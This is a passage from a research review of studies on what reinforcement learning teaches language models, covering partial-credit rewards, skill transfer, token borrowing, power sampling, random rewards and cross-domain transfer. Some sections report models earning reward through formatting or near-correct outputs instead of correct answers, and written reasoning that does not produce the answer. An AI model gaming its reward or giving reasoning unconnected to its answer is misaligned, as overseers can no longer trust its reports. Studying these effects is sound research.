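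The team also tried to shorten the plateau. Putting earlier successes back into the training groups made the jump come sooner, though the model then took longer to reach its best score. Adding the results of failed tests to the model's attempts also made the jump come sooner, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even when the feedback showed exactly which test it had failed.

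Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit. After some basic puzzles, the researchers trained the model on one of two other families of about equal difficulty. After training on the family about recognising repeated patterns of colours, the model went on to master nearly all of the target puzzles. Training on the family that treated the colours as digits of a number did not help. On a harder family, called PREPEND, the warm-up with partial credit also failed, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

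Clay and colleagues controlled the starting success rate by fine-tuning some copies of each model to produce their chosen film quotation more often and other copies to avoid it. They then ran RL, rewarding only the complete quotation. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after RL.

| Model | Raised beforehand | Left alone | Suppressed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
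| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The largest unaltered model failed completely and the second largest succeeded, so the starting success rate mattered more than size. Fine-tuning changed the outcome within each model, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of models that differ in many other ways.

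The researchers then gave partial credit, which was higher the fewer single-character changes were needed to turn the output into the quotation. With this reward, the unaltered Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%. Partial credit did not help any model that had started at 0%. The raised version of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation less often with partial credit than without it, because a nearly correct copy earned nearly the full reward.

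A second task was a single problem from AIME 2025, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y* from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (4*x* − 3*y*)(3*x* + 2*y*). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. Another language model checked whether each attempt completed five steps toward this answer, and later steps earned more credit. An attempt scored 0.6 if it completed all five steps without getting the right answer, or if it answered 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice.

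Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before RL. RL raised this to 10.2% when it rewarded only the right answer, and to 92.2% when it gave partial credit. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing. Their successes do not support so strong a claim. At 3.9%, a hundred attempts have about a 98% chance of including a solution. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% on the quotation, so a thousand attempts would almost certainly include a success. Both results count as elicitation if the base models are allowed that many attempts.

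The mathematics result also comes from one problem, used for both training and testing, with a reward based on the steps of its solution, so it does not show that the model became better at algebra. The suppressed version of the model never gave the answer 117, but with partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five steps or answering 118. It may have relearned the reasoning while the suppression still blocked the final answer.

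The Manufactoria result is better evidence that partial credit can create an ability, because the model started with no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle. But a few thousand attempts might have produced some correct programs, and the failure on PREPEND shows that the recipe does not always work.

### How far the new procedures carry over

Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, a number puzzle, to test whether practice with nested strings helps on another task. The player combines given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14. None of the models had RL training on Countdown, but some had learned its basics through rejection fine-tuning.

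| Training | Accuracy on Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|
| String functions, RL on nested strings, no Countdown basics | Failed completely |
| String functions and Countdown basics, no RL | About 17% |
| The same, then RL on single string functions | About 20% |
| The same, then RL on single and nested string functions | 35% |

On puzzles with four numbers, the last model solved about 6% and the others almost none. So RL on nested strings helped with a different task, but only when the model already knew the basics of that task. RL on single functions gave a much smaller improvement, so most of the benefit came from practicing nesting.

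It is less clear exactly what carried over to Countdown, which has no nested functions and requires the player to search for a combination that works. The model may have learned to plan a calculation in several parts, or something simpler, such as keeping track of an intermediate result for later use. Either would count as general reasoning if it helped in many task families, but Countdown is only one.

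Transfer was more limited in the logic circuits. RL had required the model to learn two macros. One simplifies X XOR (Y XOR Y) to X, because Y XOR Y is always false. The other simplifies X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) to X, because the part in brackets is always true. The model applied these correctly in all 42 test circuits where they were useful, with different variables each time, so it had not just memorised strings of tokens.

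It also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although neither fine-tuning nor RL had required this. But the model had generalised only to this closely related simplification. It never simplified (X AND Y) OR X to X in the 11 circuits that allowed it, which does not depend on finding a part that is always true or always false.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer by having a model write programs that predict the path of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. In this run, which was separate from the Manufactoria experiment, the starting model already solved some of the easiest problems, so pass/fail rewards were enough. They trained the model on six types of basic problem, including ones with rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. After about 200 steps, its success rate on the training problems jumped to around 70%.

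On new basic problems, the trained model succeeded 70–85% of the time, depending on the type. With faster balls and more complicated shapes, its success rate fell to 50–75% on easy problems, 15–50% on medium ones and below 10% on hard ones. It did well on new combinations of effects. For example, it solved 60–70% of scenes with a container that both rotated and moved, or with both a moving container and gravity, compared with almost none before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs make such combinations easy because a model can join the code for one effect to the code for another.

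The model still solved almost none of the problems whose starting conditions make the ball repeat the same path indefinitely. The researchers think these problems require a different kind of solution. But a fully correct simulation should in principle handle a repeating path, so the failure suggests that the model's programs worked only under conditions similar to those in training.

### Whether composition is a skill or general reasoning

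In all five studies, the results of RL depended on what the model could already do. The experiments with string functions, the artificial language and word problems show that the model must already know the basic operations. Those with factory puzzles and the film quotation show that some of its attempts must be good enough to earn more reward than others. RL mainly made the model more reliable when it already succeeded often. When it knew the parts but almost never combined them, RL could make combining them practical. The experiment with the artificial language gives the strongest evidence of this because the researchers knew everything the model had read.

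The ability to combine known operations could be either a skill or general reasoning under this report's definitions, depending on how many task families it helps with. Yuan and colleagues call this ability a new skill, but they use "skill" for any new strategy that makes unsolved problems solvable. They also call what transferred to Countdown a "meta-skill", which is closer to general reasoning.

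Most of the gains stayed within one family of problems. New string functions, deeper nesting and unfamiliar variables all follow the same rules as the training problems, and so do the combined effects in the bouncing-ball task. The model that could remove parts of a circuit that were always true or false could not use a different law of logic. Practice on one kind of factory puzzle helped with another only when both involved recognising patterns. These results are consistent with learning a skill that works on longer problems and more varied inputs.

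Countdown is the exception, with a large improvement from about 17% to 35%. It shows that composition can carry over to a second family if the model already knows that family's basics. On present evidence, composition is better called a skill in most of these experiments, though this one result points towards general reasoning. Needing the basics is consistent with general reasoning, since a person who reasons well also needs to know the rules of a new game before playing it. Similar results in many other families are still missing.

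## Locating the gain inside the trained model

Other researchers start from a model that RL has already improved at ordinary mathematics and try to find where the improvement lies. Some try to match its accuracy without RL, by changing how the base model's output words are selected or by adjusting the base model's internal activity as it generates text. Some compare the internals of the base model and the RL-trained model. If a simple change to the base model reproduces most of the gain, RL probably taught little beyond that change.

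### Borrowing a few tokens from the RL-trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then had the two models write answers together, one token at a time:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far, and each computes its most probable next token.
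2. If the two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token from its own probabilities as usual.
3. If they differ, the RL-trained model's token goes into the answer.
4. Both models continue from the extended text.

The RL-trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, the same rule recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

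Borrowing only 4% of the tokens changed the answers considerably. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer were borrowed, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The base model's own answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL-trained model's 6,504, so the borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the answers. The 4% figure also understates the RL-trained model's contribution, because that model has to process every position in the answer to find the few where its choice differs from the base model's.

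Borrowing tokens also preserved more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the RL-trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. At least part of what RL teaches can therefore be separated from the loss of diversity that Yue and colleagues measured.

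### The opening word and the word "Wait"

All 1,920 combined answers began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of that word alone and whether simple rules could replace the later borrowed tokens.

| How the answers were written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
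| The same, using its own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the RL-trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

Forcing the single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from RL. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain must come from something the base model could already do. It plausibly steers the model towards the kind of pre-training text in which a writer works through a problem slowly. The effect is fragile, however, because forcing "Alright, I" instead recovered only about half as much.

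The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the particular tokens the RL-trained model chose, since using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement added only 1.5 points.

Whether "Wait" helps depends on where it appears, so using it more often does not by itself explain the rest of the gain. The RL-trained model used the word about 5.7 times per answer and the base model only 0.3 times, but inserting it at a fixed type of position more than halved the base model's accuracy. In one useful case, the base model had just added two totals, and the inserted "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted some cases twice. At a routine transition, the same word interrupts reasoning that was going well.

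Visible reflection was also a small part of what the RL-trained model contributed. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were openings, pauses and similar words. Some of the wording changes probably made no difference to the result, and the experiment does not show which ones did.

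### Sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens the base model, sharpening it by other means should give the same result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power, such as 4, and then samples from the resulting distribution. This makes probable responses much more likely and nearly eliminates improbable ones.

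Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the two methods can favour different answers. In an example adapted from Karan and Du's, a model writes "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%, so it starts with "b" 60% of the time. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases that to about 84%. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete responses makes "ab" the most likely, at 61%. Power sampling therefore avoids first steps that are likely only because they lead to many continuations of middling probability.

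Computing this exactly would require the probability of every possible response. Karan and Du's algorithm approximates it by writing a block of text, choosing a random earlier position, rewriting everything after it, and keeping or rejecting the new version according to the two versions' probabilities. It repeats this ten times per block and generates roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The exponential tilt favours responses that earn a reward, but power sampling never checks whether an answer is correct, so it can help only if the base model already tends to give correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones.

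Karan and Du compared it with GRPO trained on MATH problems. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were as follows.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and did better in programming. But low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Power sampling's largest reported lead over GRPO was nearly 60 points, in programming with Phi-3.5-mini. GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the comparison mostly shows that one RL run went badly.

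Zhang, Lu and colleagues got much less from power sampling. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, which explains part of the difference. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did no better overall than taking the most probable token at every step. It also left more answers unfinished (22.4%, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling), and more of its answers ended in repetition. The failure could therefore lie in the sampling algorithm, which may work poorly on long answers. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes rewriting only where the base model is uncertain, but when Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried a related restriction, accuracy stayed at 9.8%.

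On these harder problems, RL training raised some lower-ranked tokens above the base model's top choices. Producing the base model's most likely answers more often was not enough to solve them.

### Teaching a model when to use what it knows

To explain what those preferences do, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the base model already has procedures such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that RL teaches it when to use each one.

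To find the procedures, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of reasoning models, averaged over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time, which people can often interpret. They allowed so few features in total that each one had to cover a broad type of reasoning step. For each type, they looked for a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

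Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determines which steering vector to add. Unlike the combination that Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested, the hybrid takes every token from the base model. The reasoning model only selects among 5 to 15 types of step, and a small extra network computes the vector's strength.

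For four models that another team had trained by RL alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on mathematics benchmarks. For models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the figure was about 11%. That average matches the paper's results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, and without it the average is about 8%. The fairest comparison is between two models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter base and ended with similar scores on MATH500. Their hybrids closed 60% of the gap for the RL-trained model and 15% for the distilled one.

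Control experiments support the idea that timing matters. When the researchers steered with a randomly chosen type of step, the hybrids recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap, and random vectors made them worse than the base model. These results are consistent with the failure of the fixed "Wait" rules.

The hybrid shows that the base model can carry out each step, but the RL-trained model still chooses the steps, so the result does not show that the base model could have chosen them itself. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that the search for steering vectors worked badly for them. For the larger RL-trained models, the hybrid did worse on harder problems. At 32 billion parameters, it closed 94% of the gap on school word problems but only 49% on a set of competition problems. The rest of the gap may come from finer judgement about when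 to take each step, or from something that 15 types of step cannot express.

### Rewards decided by chance

Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer can still improve a model's accuracy. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

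A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. Over many rollouts, its pushes towards correct and incorrect answers should cancel, so the improvement needs another cause. Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update moves a token's probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it never restricts increases. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason by writing code, which worked well on these problems.

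*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, whereas a Llama model managed 3.8%. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, where it found no such memorisation, the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that these gains reflect abilities the model already had and better formatting.

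*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. It also proposes that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that proposal on two published training snapshots of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training. They trained both on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, so both had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident. The later version still gained more on new arithmetic problems. With rollouts from the earlier version, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. With rollouts from the later version, the average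 gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points.

The runs behind these averages varied widely. In one of the 16 runs behind the 4.5-point average, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 gained a mean of about 0.4 points. The result with the later version's own rollouts is more robust, because its best run contributed less than a fifth of the total gain.

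In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards as well, the best of 32 runs raised arithmetic accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any arithmetic to learn from, so training must have brought out something the model already had. But picking the best of 32 runs requires knowing the correct answers, so a developer would still need some feedback to get this improvement.

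The random-reward results show that an improvement on MATH-500 in a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward taught it anything, unless the researchers also trained a copy with random rewards. Real rewards may still teach the model something. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' results are less open to this objection, because their RL-trained Qwen3 model gained more on AIME 2025 (13 points) than on any of the three older competitions, whose problems it was more likely to have seen in pre-training.

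### Features and weights that change during RL

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's internal activity changes over an RL run. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the combined activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its successive versions during training, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout and they could track how strongly it was active.

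The features that grew stronger were for layout, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step, arithmetic signs and the marks around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

The reward required the right answer inside a designated wrapper, so the team graded the answers with and without that requirement.

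| | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with the strengthened features added artificially | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Accuracy as measured by the reward more than tripled, but the model found the right answer only about 3 points more often, well within the margin of error. RL had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the required way, and adding the features to the original model had much the same effect.

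After another 2,000 steps of training, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest gain in actual reasoning that builds up more slowly than the formatting. Researchers who study a short run may therefore find mostly gains in formatting.

They also took 29 school word problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is clear elicitation, but the problems were not hard for the base model, which already solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average. Its score before RL came from taking the most probable token at each step, and a model can fail that way on a problem it often solves when sampling.

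Other methods reproduce more of the gain on easy tests than on hard ones. In one of Du and colleagues' comparisons, putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt gave 97% of the improvement from RL on school word problems, but only 36% on MATH-500. The hybrids that Venhoff and colleagues built from larger models also recovered less of the gain on harder tests, and power sampling helped on MATH-500 but not on AIME. On easy problems, a base model often needs only a suitable format or less random word choice. On harder problems, more of the gain depends on choices that nobody has reproduced without the RL-trained model.

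The changes in the weights also appear limited. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that RL mainly alters a small subnetwork, and other researchers recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance by adding the smallest possible type of LoRA adapter. These results fit what Thinking Machines found with LoRA, but we can infer little from them about how many kinds of task RL affects, because altering a few weights that the model uses for every answer can change its behaviour everywhere, and altering many may affect only one kind of puzzle.

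### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

None of this shows whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. To test this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, let a model write its full reasoning and answer, then cut the reasoning off at each token in turn and made the model answer immediately. For each cut, they measured how far the probability of the original answer differed from its probability with the full reasoning.

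The score is close to zero when the model is as confident in its answer after three words of reasoning as after three hundred, which means the reasoning did not produce the answer. A high score means the answer became likely only near the end. Qwen2.5-3B was trained with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. The score fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where RL had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

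A model can score low even when it needed its reasoning to find the answer. If it finds the answer early and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it, most of the cuts come after the decisive step. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained the model on the same puzzles to answer without writing any reasoning. They also measured whether another language model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On the puzzles with low scores on both measures, the model that answered directly was about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned first. On the other puzzles, the model that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate.

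On some puzzles, RL improved the model's answers without improving its use of written reasoning. In one example, which involved transforming a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the written steps shrank to a vague plan. The simplest explanation is that the model learned a shortcut for that type of puzzle, which is a skill. It may still have carried out several steps internally, but the gain can't have come from better checking or backtracking in the written reasoning.

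When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, the same RL made its answers depend much more on its written reasoning, and accuracy also ended higher. So whether RL improves a model's reasoning or teaches it a shortcut can depend on what the model has learned beforehand. These were small models and fairly short puzzles. On AIME problems, by contrast, changing 4% of the written tokens nearly doubled accuracy, so the text clearly matters there.

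### What location shows about breadth

Finding where training changed a model doesn't show how many kinds of task the change affects. A signal that makes the model check its work might respond only to sums that could count something twice, or it might respond to any doubtful claim. The experiments with borrowed tokens and steering vectors couldn't distinguish these possibilities because they used only mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues note that their types of reasoning step were also biased towards mathematics.

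Researchers can test how broad a change is by removing it and seeing which other abilities suffer. When Du and colleagues suppressed a group of features involved in arithmetic in the RL-trained model, accuracy on school word problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, with almost no effect on logical deduction or science questions. This suggests a narrow mechanism, but the team had picked the features partly for being more active on mathematics than on other prompts, which made a narrow result likely.

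In Karan and Du's experiments, a model trained with GRPO only on mathematics scored 20.8 points higher in programming than the base model. Lowering the base model's temperature raised its programming score by 18.3 points without any training. Most of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from less random word choice, which helps in many subjects but is not a method of reasoning. A study of transfer should also test the base model at its best temperature before crediting RL with teaching something general.

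## Transfer to untrained domains

To see how broadly RL affects a model, researchers train it on one subject, usually mathematics, and test it on others. Better first attempts in the other subjects would point to general reasoning rather than a skill. Scores there can also fall, which researchers call forgetting. They compare the model with the base model, and also with a copy given supervised fine-tuning on the same subject, because any further training might have the same effect.

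*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early results that favoured RL over supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that RL generalised better to new rules and new visual versions of arithmetic and navigation tasks. Huan and colleagues (2025) found that it transferred more broadly and preserved more of a model's other abilities. The tasks Chu and colleagues tested were close to the training tasks, since a new rule leaves much of a task unchanged. Newer experiments support only part of the wider claim by Huan and colleagues.

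### Two models trained on the same mathematics problems

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, for 200 steps of 8,192 rollouts each. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on 40,000 correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. They then tested all the models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

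| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, RL | Gemma before | Gemma, fine-tuned | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
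| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |

RL raised Qwen's score on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Gemma's on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight benchmarks, although some of Gemma's changes were under a point and may be noise. The average change was +3.4 points for Qwen and +0.9 for Gemma, but most of that came from CoQA. Without CoQA, the averages are +0.5 and −1.1. Mathematics training therefore did not consistently improve either model in other domains.

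Qwen started as a pre-trained base model, while Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show whether pre-training or later training caused the difference.

RL caused less forgetting than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and the fine-tuned Qwen got worse on 10. But the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the answers, because RL used the model's own answers and fine-tuning used another model's. Cheng and colleagues cite Howard Chen and colleagues (2026), who identify training on a model's own outputs as a major reason RL causes less forgetting. Comparing RL with rejection fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems would have been fairer.

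Some of the apparent forgetting may also come from the models not answering in the expected format. Both fine-tuned models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, which asks for a "Yes" or "No". Guessing would get some of those right, so the models probably gave answers that the scoring program could not parse.

Training on mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems raised Qwen's scores further in programming and planning, but its ToolUse score fell to 20.6%. Curves fitted to the first 200 training steps predicted mathematics scores over the next 150 steps well, but predicted transfer to programming and planning less reliably.

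### Problems lost and gained within 1,024 attempts

Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@1024. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's score fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and rose from 76.7% to 83.3% on AIME 2025. Both changes could easily be chance, because each comes from two questions, and three of those four questions had between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts.

The effect is larger on BoxNet, a puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection. RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training raised pass@1024 to 67%. Gemma's pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It solved more of the puzzles at least once, though a smaller share of its attempts succeeded. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics.

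Totals can hide large changes on individual problems. On CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, Qwen solved 238 within 1,024 attempts before RL and 228 after RL on mathematics and programming. It no longer solved 22 of the original 238, but it solved 12 new ones. One of the 22 was to compute the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After RL, every program Qwen wrote for it was too slow. On one of the 12 newly solved problems, about switching on lamps, Qwen went from no correct answers to 74.

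Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a drop in success rate from 37% to zero. But pass@1 on the whole benchmark rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the loss.

### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

To find out how RL on mathematics had changed Qwen's answers, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from before the training and 16 from after it for each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main strategy in each answer, then grouped the descriptions without being told which version of Qwen had written each answer. Testing every case and simplifying a formula counted as different strategies, while the same method in different notation counted as one.

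The average number of strategies per question fell by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78), from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the RL-trained model used one of them in all 16 answers.

In 12.7% of its answers, the RL-trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, one question asked where one pattern in a text appears close to another. The base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the RL-trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range left to search.

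A base model can be capable of using a strategy that doesn't appear in 16 of its answers. If it uses the strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will include it. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the 12.7% needs to be compared with the share of new strategies in that second batch. Without that comparison, the 12.7% shows a change in which strategies the model prefers and is weak evidence that RL created any.

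### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain transfer and forgetting with one mathematical model. It treats an answer as two choices. Given a problem *x*, the language model first picks a strategy *z* and then writes an answer *y* using that strategy:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*).

RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more probable. How far this preference carries over to a new problem depends on *c*, which measures how much the model's internal features for the two problems overlap. If RL on a single training problem multiplies the ratio of strategy A's probability to strategy B's by 16, it multiplies the same ratio on a new problem by 16^*c*. That is 4 if *c* is 0.5, and 1 (no change) if *c* is 0.

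With long training and a KL penalty close to zero, the model uses only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, weighted by overlap, and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. Suppose the base model approaches a new problem with algebra 20% of the time, with a diagram 30% and by testing every case 50%. If training supports algebra and diagrams equally, and testing every case less, the shares become 40%, 60% and 0%. The chance of choosing a workable strategy then doubles if only algebra works on this problem, but drops from 50% to zero if only testing every case works.

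In this model, fine-tuning eliminates more strategies than RL does, because it supports only the strategy demonstrated for a training problem, while RL supports every strategy that works on it. The strategies that survive fine-tuning are therefore the teacher's, which may explain why Gemma lost more than Qwen after both were fine-tuned on solutions from a Qwen model.

The same mechanism can raise or lower pass@1024 without the model learning a new strategy. The score depends heavily on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts, so RL can raise or lower it by making a rare but successful strategy more or less likely, respectively.

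This account fits the results, including the lost sorting method, but it doesn't yet predict them. Cheng and colleagues do not measure how much mathematics overlaps with each benchmark, so the model could have fit a gain or a loss on almost any of them. The model also assumes a fixed list of strategies. It can show that reweighting them is enough to produce these patterns, but it isn't evidence against the invention of new strategies because it cannot represent that process.

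### Which subjects help which

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each of four domains (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles), using 5,000 problems per domain. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained between the first and last training steps.

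| Training subject | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model got better at mathematics whichever domain it was trained on, and training on knights and knaves problems helped almost as much as training on mathematics. There was little transfer in the other direction. The model reached 98% in logic after training on logic, but no more than 33% after training on anything else. Only training on puzzles improved its puzzle performance much.

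Yang and colleagues also trained models on two or three subjects in different orders. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8% in logic, compared with 95.4% for one trained on all three together. If each subject mainly strengthened one shared way of reasoning, the order should matter much less.

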